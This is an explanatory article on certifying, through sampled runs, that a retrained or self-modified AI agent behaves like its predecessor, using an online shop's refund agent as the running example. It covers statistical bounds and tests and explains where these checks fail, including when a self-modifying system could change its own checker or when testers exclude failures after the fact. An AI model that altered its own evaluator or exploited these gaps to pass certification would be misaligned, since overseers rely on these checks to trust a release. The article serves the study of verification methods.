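# Certifying by sampled runs that a modified AI system behaves as its predecessor, and why rare failures escape

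## What a statistical certificate claims

Developers often retrain an AI system on new data, fine-tune it (train it further on a small set of examples chosen for one purpose) or rewrite the program around it, and some systems now propose such changes to themselves. Someone must then decide whether the modified system, the successor, can replace the one in use, the predecessor. *AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) covers an everyday case in which an organisation runs an AI agent, a program in which a language model acts through software tools, and has to approve a new model or a stricter safety gate before it goes live.

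The decision often rests on trial runs, in which the developer tests the successor on many inputs, counts its failures, and infers how often it would fail on all inputs of that kind. A statistical certificate consists of a claim about a system produced by such a procedure and an upper bound on the probability that the procedure makes the claim when it is false. For example, a certificate might state "with 95% confidence, the successor fails on fewer than 0.1% of requests".

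### Why the successor needs its own evidence

A neural network uses largely the same weights, the numbers that training adjusts, for every input, so a change made for one purpose can alter unrelated answers. *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks* (2026) notes that fine-tuning can affect capabilities that already worked well, and that larger updates tend to have wider effects that developers cannot easily predict or verify.

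In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) gave the same questions to older and newer versions of several language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. On 3,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, Alibaba's Qwen3 scored 2.1 percentage points higher than Qwen2.5, but it missed 365 of the 1,245 questions that Qwen2.5 had answered correctly (29.3%). The average still rose because about 430 other answers went from wrong to right. Some of these changes were probably luck. The models answered without writing out any reasoning, and Qwen2.5 was right less than half the time, so many of its correct answers may have been guesses. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that Qwen2.5 mostly solved, only 31 of 1,196 correct answers became wrong (2.6%).

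More recent commercial models show losses of a similar size. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) compared how well versions of Google's Gemini judge whether a search result is relevant. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite misjudged 5.7% of the cases that version 3.1 had judged correctly, and Gemini 3.8 Flash misjudged 2.3% of those that 3.7 Flash had judged correctly.

Even a narrow update can change a model's behavior in other fields. In *Where Did the Update Go?*, Usama and Qadir (2026) fine-tuned a Qwen model on medical material and then tested it on questions from other fields. Accuracy on those questions rose by 1.1 points, which would not cause concern by itself, but 9.9% of the model's decisions had changed.

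### Why developers sample instead of proving

The strictest standard for a modification would be a proof. In 2003 Jürgen Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine, a program that rewrites itself only after it has found a formal proof that the rewrite is useful. In *Statistical Gödel Machines*, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) say the practical difficulty is obtaining the necessary model and proof for changes to a complex learning system, and use a statistical certificate instead. According to *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025), existing systems that edit their own code rely on gains on a benchmark (a standard test set) and require no proof.

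One obstacle to proof is the number of possible inputs. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^50 inputs of ten tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier that can only query the model, and must never be wrong about the whole set of inputs, needs in the worst case a number of queries proportional to the size of that set. Access to the weights helps, but not enough. *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) states that, for some families of networks and specifications, any verifier that always decides whether the network meets the specification needs time that grows exponentially with the number of ReLU units, a common kind of artificial neuron. The same paper warns against the popular shortcut of treating a search that finds no failing input as proof that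 none exists.

Narrower claims can still be proved. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) computes guaranteed bounds on the probability that a model's response to a given prompt satisfies a property. The program builds a tree of possible responses, always extends the most likely unfinished one, and checks each response when it is complete. The total probability of the responses that pass is a lower bound, and one minus the total probability of those that fail is an upper bound. The gap narrows as the tree grows. With the same budget, the program certified as risky up to 7.6 times as many prompts as a sampling-based verifier did. For claims about a whole distribution of prompts, however, Wadhwa and colleagues sample prompts at random and report a confidence interval. An agent's run also depends on databases and other people's replies, which the model's token probabilities do not cover.

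Sampling requires far less of the system. According to Legay, Delahaye and Bensalem (2010), in *Statistical Model Checking*, one only needs to be able to run it. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) gives the same reason for the move towards statistical verification of neural networks, but adds that the answer has a probability of error and that its reliability depends on how the testers draw their sample.

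### An agent that handles refund requests

An online shop might use an AI agent to handle refund requests. The agent can look up orders, pay customers and send messages. The shop has fine-tuned a successor to write shorter replies, and wants to be sure that the successor has not started paying refunds before checking the orders.

A run is one execution of the system on one input, from start to end, including every random choice along the way. Here a run begins with one refund request and ends when the agent closes the case. It includes the wording the model happens to produce and the replies of a simulated customer.

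A property is a condition that each finished run either satisfies or violates. The shop's property is "no payment before the order is checked". A small program reads the run's log and fails the run if any payment lacks an earlier check of that order. A run with no payments passes, even if the agent turned down a valid claim or insulted the customer; the shop would have to write separate properties to catch those failures. Legay and colleagues call a property bounded if a finite run is enough to decide it. The shop limits each run to, say, 40 steps so that every run gets a verdict.

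Statistical model checking simulates runs of a system and checks each one to decide or estimate how likely the system is to satisfy such a property. The field began with computer networks and similar systems. In a typical specification from *A survey of statistical model checking* (Agha and Palmskog, 2018), the probability that a queue holds more than five messages within some time limit must be less than 0.01. The refund property has the same form.

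Each run then amounts to the toss of a biased coin. The failure probability, p, is the probability that a run drawn from a stated distribution fails, so it depends on the distribution as well as the agent. Suppose the successor always checks the order except when the customer has pasted in an official-looking order confirmation, in which case it skips the check 2% of the time. If one request in a hundred contains such a text, p is 0.02%. If testers put the text into half of their requests, p is 1% for the same agent.

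A system's operational distribution is the distribution of inputs and circumstances it meets in use. The shop cares about p under that distribution, but its test measures p under whatever distribution the testers drew from.

### The failure rate and the error rate of the procedure

*Statistical Model Checking*, an introduction from the Verimag laboratory in Grenoble, separates the question of how large a probability is from the question of whether it lies above or below a given threshold. A certificate for the successor answers the second question. The threshold is the tolerance, ε, which is the largest failure rate the certificate allows. The shop sets it before the test. At ε = 0.1% and 10,000 requests a day, nearly ten unchecked payments a day would still be within tolerance.

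The procedure can itself go wrong. By chance the runs may contain no failure although the successor fails too often. The error probability, δ, limits how often this happens. Usama and Qadir define their certificates in this way, as a property of the audit procedure, and for the refund agent the definition comes to this:

whenever p ≥ ε, the probability that the procedure issues the certificate is at most δ.

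The confidence level is 1 − δ, so 95% confidence means δ = 5%. Notation varies between authors. Usama and Qadir write α for the error probability, and Verimag uses δ for the precision of an estimate.

| | What it is | In the refund example | What determines it |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | Failure probability | Share of requests on which the successor pays before checking | The system and the distribution of requests; nobody knows its value |
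| ε | Tolerance | 0.1% | The shop's choice before the test |
| δ | Error probability | 5% | The shop's choice before the test |

A shop might sample 3,000 runs and, only if none of them fails, certify that the failure probability p is below a tolerance of 0.1%. If p were exactly 0.1%, a single run would pass with probability 0.999, and all 3,000 would pass with probability 0.999^3000, or 0.0497. For any larger p, this probability is smaller, so the procedure's error probability δ is just under 5%. More runs would lower δ or allow a stricter tolerance, but would not change p.

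The shop can also make the opposite mistake of withholding the certificate from a successor that deserves it, and δ does not limit how often this happens. A successor with p = 0.01%, a tenth of the shop's limit, would produce at least one failure in 3,000 runs about 26% of the time, and the shop would reject it. Wu and colleagues observe that a procedure that rejects every proposal never makes a false adoption. A low δ is therefore of little use unless good successors have a fair chance of passing.

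### Why 95% confidence is not a 95% chance of safety

The 95% describes the test procedure. If a successor that is not good enough were tested many times, the procedure would withhold the certificate at least 95 times in 100. So if none of the 3,000 runs fails, it does not follow that p is below 0.1% with a probability of 95%. The successor being tested has one particular p, and the runs did not make it random.

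The share of certificates that are true depends on what developers submit, even though every certificate can truthfully state "95% confidence". Suppose two developers use the 3,000-run procedure, and every successor is either good, with p = 0.001%, or bad, with p = 0.1%. Good successors pass 97% of the time and bad ones 5% of the time. If a careful developer submits 900 good successors and 100 bad ones, about 873 good ones and 5 bad ones pass, so fewer than 1% of the certificates are false. If a careless developer submits 10 good successors and 990 bad ones, about 10 good ones and 49 bad ones pass, so more than 80% of the certificates are false.

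Calculating the probability that this successor is safe requires a prior, which is a distribution that describes how plausible each value of p is before the runs. Bayes' rule then combines the prior with the results. In the example, the mix of good and bad submissions served as the prior. A shop with its first successor has no such record, so it must assume a prior. If it treats all values of p from 0 to 1 as equally plausible, 3,000 clean runs give a probability of 95.03% that p is below 0.1%. This nearly equals the confidence level, which may be one reason people confuse the two. But that prior also implies an even chance, before the first run, that the agent pays unchecked on more than half of all requests, which hardly anyone who had worked with the predecessor would believe. Other priors give different probabilities from the same 3,000 runs.

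### What every bound assumes

The arithmetic behind 0.999^3000 is correct, but it applies to the refund agent only under four conditions. The testers must draw the runs independently from the stated distribution, the system must stay unchanged from the first run through deployment, the check must judge each run correctly, and the testers must fix the claim before they see the data. Statisticians can relax some of these conditions, with trade-offs, but any bound on p from sampled runs needs them in some form.

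Independence is easier to violate than it seems. If the shop runs each of 100 old requests 30 times, it has 3,000 runs but still only 100 requests, and any kind of request missing from those 100 is missing from every run. Wu and colleagues similarly note that random draws from a fixed pool of test items support claims only about that pool. Legay and colleagues restrict the method to purely probabilistic systems, in which every choice has a probability. This restriction matters for fraud because a customer who studies the agent and adjusts his story until it pays is not a draw from any distribution the shop has written down, so the certificate does not cover him.

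The shop may not be able to freeze the system. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes how providers of hosted language models update weights, safety policies and serving infrastructure while keeping the same address for customers. A shop that rents its model this way could lose the certified system without noticing. Preparing a model for release can also change it. *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks* reports that merging a small fine-tuning update into a model's weights involves rounding that can wipe out most of the update, so a developer who tests before the merge and ships after it has tested a different system. Regrouping requests on the hardware can also change a model's answers. When Usama and Qadir did this with an unchanged model, 11–21% of its answers in open-ended chat changed in substance. A frozen system may behave randomly, but the source of the randomness has to stay the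 same between test and use.

Wu and colleagues also distinguish between freezing a trained model and freezing its training recipe. A certificate for the trained model does not cover the recipe, and running the recipe again produces a new model that needs new evidence.

Wadhwa and colleagues state that their guarantees are relative to the oracle, the program that decides whether a response is acceptable. The oracle may be anything from a string match to another language model acting as judge. Certificates based on sampled runs depend on the checker in the same way. If the shop's log reader misses half of the unchecked payments, the certificate bounds only the failures the log reader catches, and the true p could be almost 0.2%. When a system modifies itself, a modification could also change the checker. Wu and colleagues therefore place the evaluator, the test data and the record of past tests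 in a protected layer that no candidate can alter.

The shop has to fix the claim before it sees the runs, because otherwise it can make almost any sample look clean. Say one of 3,000 runs fails, and the shop then decides that the request was too odd to count and excludes requests of that type. The remaining runs contain no failure, but the 5% no longer applies, since the shop would have found some other exclusion for some other failure. Or say the shop uses 3,000 runs to test ten unrelated properties, each of which the successor violates with probability 0.1% per run, and publishes a certificate for whichever shows no violation. The chance that at least one property shows none is about 40%. Extending an unsuccessful test until it succeeds has a similar effect, unless the shop planned for this with a test designed for repeated looks at the data. Usama and Qadir have the developer publish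 a cryptographic fingerprint of the claim's scope before training starts, so that nobody can change the scope afterwards. They also exclude from the audit any input that helped to train or select the successor, because a successor selected for passing certain runs will pass them again, whatever its p.

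## Estimating how often a property fails

Legay and colleagues list three pieces of software that statistical model checking needs: a simulator that generates runs, a monitor that decides whether each run satisfies the property, and a statistical algorithm that turns the verdicts into an answer. For the refund agent, the simulator draws a request and plays the customer, and the monitor reads the log of each finished run. The algorithm receives only a list of true or false verdicts, so the same algorithm works for a computer network and for a language model.

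### Writing the property in temporal logic

The sentence "no payment before the order is checked" is good enough for a conversation but not for a program. Temporal logic is a notation for statements about the order of events in a run, with fixed rules for when each statement is true. Most properties use three operators:

- *Always A*: A holds at every step. ("Always, the amount paid is at most the price of the order.")
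- *Eventually A*: A holds at some step. ("Eventually, the agent closes the case.")
- *A until B*: B holds at some step, and A holds at every step before it.

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of formal methods for language-model agents, uses *until* as the basic operator and derives *eventually* and *always* from it. "Eventually B" means "true until B", and "always A" means that "not A" never happens.

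The correct formula for the refund property is "either no payment until a check, or always no payment". The second part is needed because *until* requires the check to happen at some point. If the agent turns down a request without looking anything up, the run contains neither a payment nor a check, so it would violate "no payment until a check" although the shop wants it to pass.

Such mistakes are common when a language model does the translation. Dantas and colleagues report that nl2spec, which uses a language model to turn English into temporal logic, was 86.1% accurate when a person helped resolve ambiguities and 44.4% accurate without that help. If the formula is wrong, the shop gets a valid certificate for a property it did not mean.

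A full specification adds a time limit and a probability. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (2025) uses PCTL, a logic for stating that the probability of "eventually A" or "always A" is above or below a given number. Written this way, the shop's requirement is that the refund formula holds over the first 40 steps with probability above 0.999, which is the same as a failure probability p below 0.1%.

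The monitor for this formula is the shop's log reader. It keeps a list of the orders the agent has checked and returns false if it reaches a payment for an order that is not on the list. If it reaches the end of the log without finding one, it returns true. It needs the order numbers because a monitor that recorded only that a check had happened would pass a run in which the agent checks one order and pays for another.

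*AgentLTL* (2026) applies temporal logic in this way to the tool calls of language-model agents and ties each call to the particular things it concerns. Its introductory example has two runs that end in the same answer. The agent searches and reads files before answering in the first run and retrieves nothing in the second. The first run satisfies all three of the example's properties and the second violates all three, but a check of the final answer would miss this difference.

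### Why every run needs a verdict

Without a time limit, some runs never show whether the property holds. One bad step refutes an "always" statement, but no finite run can confirm it. An "eventually" statement has the opposite problem, because one good step confirms it but no finite run can refute it. Reijsbergen, de Boer and colleagues (2014), in *On Hypothesis Testing for Statistical Model Checking*, therefore require that, with probability 1, both the run and the check finish in finite time.

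Discarding the undecided runs can hide failures. Suppose the agent gets stuck in a loop on 5% of requests, and the shop tests "eventually, the agent closes the case". Only runs in which the agent closes the case produce a verdict, so the estimated failure rate would be zero. PRISM, a widely used model checker, has a cruder safeguard. According to its manual, it cuts each run at 10,000 steps by default and reports an error if the property is still undecided on any of them. The problem cannot arise for "eventually, within ten steps", because every run decides that property by its tenth step.

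The claim also applies only to behavior within the step limit. If the shop stops its test runs at 40 steps but lets the deployed agent run longer, the certificate does not cover a payment at step 41.

### How many runs an estimate needs

If k of n runs fail, the natural estimate of p is k/n. The tolerance ε is now the largest difference between the estimate and p that the shop will accept, and δ is the probability of a larger difference. The Chernoff–Hoeffding bound relates ε and δ to n.

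Take the chance that the estimate is too high by ε or more, which means that k − np is at least nε. For any positive number s, this is the same event as e^(s(k−np)) being at least e^(snε). A quantity that is never negative reaches a given level with a probability of at most its average divided by that level, so the chance is at most e^(−snε) times the average of e^(s(k−np)). Because the runs are independent, this average is a product of n equal factors, one for each run, and Wassily Hoeffding proved that each factor is at most e^(s²/8), whatever p is. The bound is then e^(−snε + ns²/8). It is smallest at s = 4ε, where it equals e^(−2nε²). Estimates that are too low obey the same bound, so

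P(|k/n − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²).

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for n gives

n = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, n is ln(40)/0.0002, or 18,445 runs after rounding up. Increasing confidence by cutting δ from 5% to 0.5% adds about 62% to the number of runs, whereas doubling precision by halving ε quadruples it.

The formula does not contain p, so the shop can compute n before it knows anything about the successor. But leaving out p is a disadvantage when failures are uncommon. An estimate within one percentage point is useless if the shop tolerates a failure rate of only 0.1%, and the formula requires more than 1.8 million runs to come within 0.1 percentage points.

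### Exact and Bayesian intervals

The Clopper–Pearson interval needs fewer runs because it uses the exact binomial probabilities of the results instead of a bound on them. Suppose 6 of 3,000 runs fail, an estimate of 0.2%. The upper end of the 95% interval is the value of p at which six or fewer failures would have a probability of only 2.5%. The lower end is the value at which six or more failures would have that probability. In general the two ends are the δ/2 quantile of the Beta(k, n−k+1) distribution and the 1−δ/2 quantile of Beta(k+1, n−k), which any statistics package can compute. (With no failures, the lower end is 0.)

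Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2025) calculate in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* that 9,701 runs, about half of the 18,445 above, are always enough for a Clopper–Pearson interval that extends at most 0.01 to either side. For a given number of runs, the interval is widest when half of them fail and much narrower when failures are uncommon.

A Bayesian interval requires a prior. If the prior treats all values of p as equally plausible, the distribution of p after k failures in n runs is Beta(k+1, n−k+1), and the interval is its central 95%. The table compares the methods on the same data. Its last row is the textbook interval, which treats the estimate as normally distributed.

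| Method | 95% interval for p after 6 failures in 3,000 runs |
|---|---|
| Chernoff–Hoeffding | 0 to 2.68% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 0.07% to 0.43% |
| Bayesian, all values equally plausible | 0.09% to 0.43% |
| Bayesian, optimistic prior Beta(1, 999) | 0.07% to 0.33% |
| Textbook normal interval | 0.04% to 0.36% |

With the flat prior, the Bayesian upper end almost equals the Clopper–Pearson one, since they are quantiles of nearly the same distribution. The Clopper–Pearson 95% describes how reliable the procedure is over repeated use, whereas the Bayesian 95% is a probability about this successor that holds only if one accepts the prior. The optimistic prior has the same effect as using the flat prior with 998 extra clean runs, and lowers the upper end by a quarter. A developer with good grounds for the optimistic prior benefits from using it, but choosing it because it gives a better number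 amounts to making up those runs.

A 95% Bayesian interval contains the true p 95% of the time only on average over the prior, and for particular values of p it can do so much less often. With the flat prior and 3,000 runs, the lower end is never below 0.0008%, even when no run fails, so the interval always misses a true p smaller than that. A Bayesian interval therefore cannot simply replace a guarantee that has to hold at every p, though missing such small values hardly matters for the refund agent, because the shop worries only about the upper end.

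An interval also gives a test of whether p is below a threshold. The answer is yes if the whole interval lies below the threshold and no if the whole interval lies above it. After 6 failures in 3,000 runs, the Clopper–Pearson interval contains the shop's 0.1% threshold, so the test is inconclusive.

### Wald's sequential test

Fixing the number of runs in advance is wasteful when the answer is obvious early. If 3,000 runs are planned and 20 of the first 100 fail, the rest are unnecessary. The statistician Abraham Wald designed the sequential probability ratio test for such cases. It allows a decision after each run while still limiting the probability of error.

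The test chooses between two hypotheses with a gap between them. The shop considers a successor bad if p is at least 0.1%, and could consider it good if p is at most 0.02%. The values in between form the indifference region. The gap is necessary because, as Reijsbergen and colleagues point out, the ratio on which the test relies is always 1 if both hypotheses use the same value, so the test couldn't distinguish them.

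That ratio, R, is the probability of the results so far if p = 0.1%, divided by their probability if p = 0.02%. After n runs with k failures,

R = (0.001/0.0002)^k × (0.999/0.9998)^(n−k).

R starts at 1. Each failure multiplies it by 5, and each clean run lowers it by about 0.08%. Let β be the probability of rejecting a good successor. Wald's rule is to certify the successor as soon as R falls to δ/(1−β) and to reject it as soon as R rises to (1−δ)/β. If both error probabilities are 5%, the thresholds are 1/19 and 19.

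If no run fails, R reaches 1/19 after 3,679 runs and the shop issues the certificate. A single failure before then delays the certificate until run 5,690. The shop rejects the successor if a second failure comes within about the first 340 runs or a third within about the first 2,350.

These thresholds limit the errors because every sequence of results that ends in a certificate is at least 19 times as probable under p = 0.02% as under p = 0.1%. Summed over all such sequences, the chance of a certificate at p = 0.1% is at most 1/19 of the chance at p = 0.02%, so it cannot exceed 5.3%, slightly more than the 5% the shop asked for. Legay and colleagues note that Wald's thresholds keep the sum of the two error probabilities within its planned total but can let one of them slightly exceed its own limit. A shop that insists on 5% can set the threshold for a certificate at 1/20 instead, which takes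 3,743 clean runs.

The next table shows how the test with thresholds 1/19 and 19 treats different successors.

| True p | Chance of a certificate | Average number of runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 3,679 |
| 0.01% | 99.7% | about 4,600 |
| 0.02% | 97% | about 5,800 |
| 0.05% | 54% | about 8,000 |
| 0.1% | 5.1% | about 4,000 |

A successor with p = 0.01% almost always passes the sequential test, but the rule of 3,000 clean runs would reject it about a quarter of the time. A plan that fixes the number of runs and allows up to four failures needs about 9,150 runs to keep both errors at 5% for the same two hypotheses. The sequential test averages fewer runs than that in every row of the table.

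At p = 0.05%, inside the indifference region, the test takes longest, and either result is about equally likely. Failures raise R about as fast as clean runs lower it, so R fluctuates until it crosses a threshold by chance. The test eventually stops with probability 1, but its length can't be known in advance and may be much longer than average.

The harm from a wrong answer inside the region depends on where the shop puts the region. Here its upper end is the tolerance, so a certificate issued at p = 0.05% is true, and the only loss is that an acceptable successor often fails the test. Many tools centre the region on the threshold. With a threshold of 0.1% and a region from 0.05% to 0.15%, a successor with p = 0.12% is over the limit, yet the test may certify it far more than 5% of the time. Reijsbergen and colleagues state that the error bounds hold only when p lies outside the region.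 The user of such a tool therefore has to read a certificate of "below 0.1%" as showing only that p is below 0.15%.

Every test has a weakness when p is very close to the threshold, and Reijsbergen and colleagues classify tests by that weakness. Wald's test may give the wrong answer too often, and tests built on intervals may give no answer. The tests they call Azuma and Darling remain correct and always reach a decision, but may need an enormous number of runs. They also mention a Bayesian version of Wald's test, whose correctness depends on the choice of prior.

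### Tools that miss their stated confidence

The guarantees of the intervals and tests above hold only if the software implements them faithfully, and much of it uses approximations instead. Budde and colleagues call a method sound if its intervals contain the true value at least as often as the stated confidence level, for every possible p. The textbook normal interval falls far short of this standard when failures are uncommon. If none of 3,000 runs fails, the interval shrinks to the single point 0. A successor with p = 0.01% produces no failures in 74% of such tests, so its "95%" interval misses the true value at least 74% of the time. Budde and colleagues also reject the more refined Wilson and Agresti–Coull intervals, whose confidence level holds only on average over p.

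Stopping rules can also make the stated confidence level inaccurate. The Chow–Robbins method recomputes a normal interval after every run and stops when the interval is narrow enough. Its confidence level is guaranteed only as the target width approaches zero, not at any fixed width. Using Clopper–Pearson intervals instead does not fix this, because their width depends on the estimate, so the rule tends to stop at particular estimates.

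Budde and colleagues checked the default methods of eleven tools. Of the eight that estimate a probability from a fixed number of runs, five used a sound method, and three of those five used the wasteful Chernoff–Hoeffding bound. Of the ten that choose the number of runs to reach a given precision, only two used a sound method, and both used that bound.

Budde and colleagues measured how often intervals with a stated confidence of 95% contain the right value. They repeated the analysis 5,000 times for each of 44 benchmark problems that ask for an average, such as a cost per run. Normal intervals fell significantly short of 95% on 10 problems, and their lowest rate was 90.8%. Chow–Robbins intervals did so on 16, and on one of those they contained the right value only 72.3% of the time. Most of the shortfalls were mild, and Chow–Robbins averaged 93.7%.

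Rare, large outcomes make the normal interval even less reliable. In another of their examples, one run in a thousand yields 1,000 and the rest yield nothing, so the true average is 1. With 500 runs, the normal 95% interval contained that average only 39% of the time, because 61% of such samples contain no large outcome. A shop that estimates its average loss from unchecked refunds could easily have the same problem.

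For probabilities, Budde and colleagues recommend Clopper–Pearson throughout. If the user specifies a precision, the tool should compute the worst-case number of runs beforehand and then carry out all of them. A two-step procedure can save runs by using part of δ for a rough first estimate and planning the remaining runs from it. They consider Wald's test sound and efficient for comparing p with one threshold, as long as the user accepts the indifference region as the margin of error. For averages, they recommend the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which requires known limits on the value of a single run, such as a cap on refunds. The advice on probabilities requires only independent true-or-false results, so it applies to the refund agent without change.

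### First uses on language-model agents

Each run takes far more computation when it uses a language model. Blando, Guerrazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Agentic Agent-based Models*, measured the difference with MultiVeStA, a statistical model checker that can drive an external simulator. They used Schelling's model of segregation, in which members of two groups live on a grid and move when too few of their neighbours belong to their own group. In one version, all the inhabitants followed a fixed rule. In the other, a small Qwen model judged the neighbours of a single inhabitant, which took 61 model calls per simulation.

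MultiVeStA stopped after 20 simulations of each version, when its 95% intervals for the share of satisfied inhabitants were at most 0.1 wide. The original version took about 2 seconds in total, and the version with the language model took 8,917 seconds, or about 7.4 minutes per simulation. At that speed, the 9,701 runs needed for a worst-case Clopper–Pearson interval would take 50 days on the same machine. Independent runs can proceed in parallel, so more hardware would shorten the wait but not reduce the total cost.

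The statistical comparison found no difference between the versions, but it had little chance of detecting one. Only one of the grid's roughly 320 inhabitants used the language model. Its satisfaction could directly change the overall share by only 0.3 percentage points, while the intervals could be ten points wide. Blando and colleagues also estimated an average, not the probability of a failure. Budde and colleagues list Chow–Robbins as MultiVeStA's default stopping rule. If Blando and colleagues kept that default, 20 simulations are few, because the rule's guarantee holds only in the limit.

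In preliminary checks, the two smallest language models sometimes got stuck while generating tool calls and never finished, which left those runs without a verdict. Blando and colleagues excluded both models from the full simulations, which is reasonable when choosing a component. A developer certifying an agent that can get stuck would have to set a time limit and decide beforehand whether a stuck run counts as a failure.

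Such work remains scarce. Of the 38 studies that Dantas and colleagues reviewed, 13 used temporal logic and only one, ProbGuard, used probabilistic methods. ProbGuard learns a model of an agent's behaviour from recorded runs, uses it to calculate how likely the agent is to reach an unsafe state, and issues warnings during operation. Certifying a successor with fresh runs before release is a different task. The count is probably too low, since a repeated search found 11 eligible studies missing from the review, including AgentGuard, which also checks probabilities while the agent is running.

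## Testing whether two systems behave the same

The methods described so far compare one system with a fixed limit, and they cover only the properties that someone wrote down. The shop may want a broader assurance, that its new refund agent simply behaves as the old one did. That phrase has several exact readings, listed here from the strictest down:

- *Indistinguishable*: no test can tell the systems apart, even a test that copies a system in the middle of a run and continues the copies separately.
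- *Equal distributions*: on every input, both systems produce the same runs with the same probabilities.
- *Close distributions*: the two distributions of runs differ by at most a tolerance.
- *Equal failure rates*: each property on a list has the same failure probability in both systems.

If two systems are indistinguishable, their distributions are equal, and so are their failure rates. Close distributions don't imply equal failure rates on a list of properties, or the reverse. When the distributions are close, every failure probability is nearly the same, even for properties nobody listed, but not necessarily exactly the same. When only the failure rates on the list are equal, anything not on the list can still change.

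### Bisimulation

The strictest definition of "behaving the same" comes from the theory of concurrent processes, which are programs that run side by side and react to each other. Robin Milner's bisimulation requires each of two processes to match every move of the other at every stage. *Bisimulation through probabilistic testing* (Larsen and Skou, 1991) extended it to processes that move at random. *A Spectrum of Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulations* (Spork, Baier and colleagues, 2024) defines a probabilistic bisimulation as a way of sorting all the states of both systems into groups, so that any two states in a group have the same local properties and the same total probability of moving into each group. The systems are bisimilar if some such sorting puts their starting states in the same group.

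Two systems can produce the same logs with the same frequencies without being bisimilar. Suppose two refund agents both ask for the order number and then approve half of all doubtful claims at random. One draws its random number at the start and stores it in a private file, while the other draws it at the end. A tester who sees only the logs of finished runs can't tell them apart. But the tester could also pause each agent halfway through a doubtful claim, make ten copies and let them all continue. The copies of the first agent would always agree, while the copies of the second would all agree only 0.2% of the time. Larsen and Skou allow this kind of copying in their tests and prove that repeated testing can separate processes that are not bisimilar with a probability as close to one as the tester likes.

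If no copy of an agent makes an unchecked payment, such a payment may be impossible or merely improbable. The proof therefore needs Larsen and Skou's minimal probability assumption, which puts a fixed lower limit on the probability of any step that can happen. With a limit of 1%, the chance that 300 copies would all avoid a possible payment is less than 5%. With a limit of one in a billion, the tester would need about three billion copies for the same confidence, and without a limit, no number of copies would be enough. A language model usually gives every token in its vocabulary some positive probability, so any limit that holds for it is far too small to help.

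Whether the shop needs an equivalence this strict depends on who observes the agent. In *A Testing Scenario for Probabilistic Automata*, Stoelinga and Vaandrager treat a system's behaviour as what an outside observer perceives, so an observer who can do less gives a weaker equivalence. Deng and Feng, in *Probabilistic bisimilarity as testing equivalence*, prove that simple tests are enough to capture bisimilarity when processes have finitely many states and all their internal choices are random. Kwiatkowska and Norman also allow internal choices with no assigned probability, and two such processes can pass each test equally often without being bisimilar. The shop's customers can't copy the agent mid-conversation, so if it starts each case afresh, equal distributions are as good as bisimilarity for them.

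### Allowing small differences

Requiring equal distributions is still stricter than most developers want. *Computing Distances between Probabilistic Automata* (2011) points out that the probabilities in a model of a system often come from observations or theoretical estimates, so a slight difference should not count as much as a large one. Retraining also shifts most of a language model's probabilities at least slightly, so a retrained model will almost never have exactly the same distribution as its predecessor.

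One way to allow for this is to set a tolerance on the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of runs. If the distance is at most 0.05% and the predecessor pays unchecked in 0.03% of runs, the successor does so in at most 0.08%. The same margin applies to every other property. Nobody can estimate this distance for long replies from a practical number of runs, because almost every reply in the sample occurs only once. The distance also ignores how much two runs differ. A successor that adds one space to the end of every reply could be at the maximum distance of 100%.

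Qin, Hashemi and colleagues (2023), in *Conformance Testing for Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems*, compare individual runs instead. They study software that controls vehicles, aircraft and spacecraft. The tester feeds the same input to both systems and measures how far apart their outputs get. The systems conform if this gap is at most r in all but a share q of the pairs. (Qin and colleagues write ε and δ for r and q, so their δ is not an error probability.)

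Conformance lets a tester transfer results from one system to the other. Suppose an aircraft has to stay above an altitude of 1,000, the original controller keeps it above 1,200 in 95% of flights, and a modified controller stays within 200 of the original in 95%. Each condition fails in at most 5% of flights, so both hold in at least 90%, and in those flights the modified controller keeps the aircraft above 1,000. But the transferred guarantee can be too weak to use. In a simulated car that Qin and colleagues tested, one controller met its requirement with a margin of 0.30 in 95% of runs, but a second controller's path differed from the first's by up to 0.71 in 95% of runs. The guaranteed margin for the second controller was therefore −0.41, which does not rule out a violation, even though its measured margin was 0.11.

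Qin and colleagues use conformal prediction to find r. With 1,000 pairs and q = 5%, they sort the gaps and set r to the 951st smallest. A new pair's gap exceeds r with probability at most 5%, but this is an average over all the samples of 1,000 pairs that the tester could have drawn, so the probability can be higher for the sample actually drawn. A tester who wants a certificate with its own error probability δ can fix r in advance, count the pairs whose gap exceeds it, and compute a Clopper–Pearson interval for the true share of such pairs.

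A system with a lot of randomness may not conform to an exact copy of itself. If two systems each output an independent random number between 0 and 1, the numbers lie within 0.1 of each other only 19% of the time. Two runs of an unchanged language model on the same request can differ just as much in wording. The shop would therefore have to measure the gap in something that should stay fixed, such as the amount paid.

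Wang, Bonakdarpoor and colleagues (2020), in *Probabilistic Conformance for Cyber-Physical Systems*, avoid this problem by comparing how often each system satisfies each specification. For example, they tested whether full and simplified models of a Toyota powertrain conform in startup time. This is the equal-failure-rates reading with a tolerance. Qin and colleagues object that two systems can conform in this sense and still behave completely differently in individual runs.

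### Comparing samples of text

A test of whether two systems have the same output distribution doesn't need a list of properties to check. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents such a test for people who rent a language model through a provider's interface and want to know whether the provider has altered it. The user collects several replies to each of a few prompts from both the rented model and a trusted copy. A developer could compare a successor with its predecessor in the same way.

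The test gives any two replies to the same prompt a score, the number of positions at which they have the same token. It then computes

D = (average score for a pair of predecessor replies) + (average score for a pair of successor replies) − 2 × (average score for a pair with one reply from each system).

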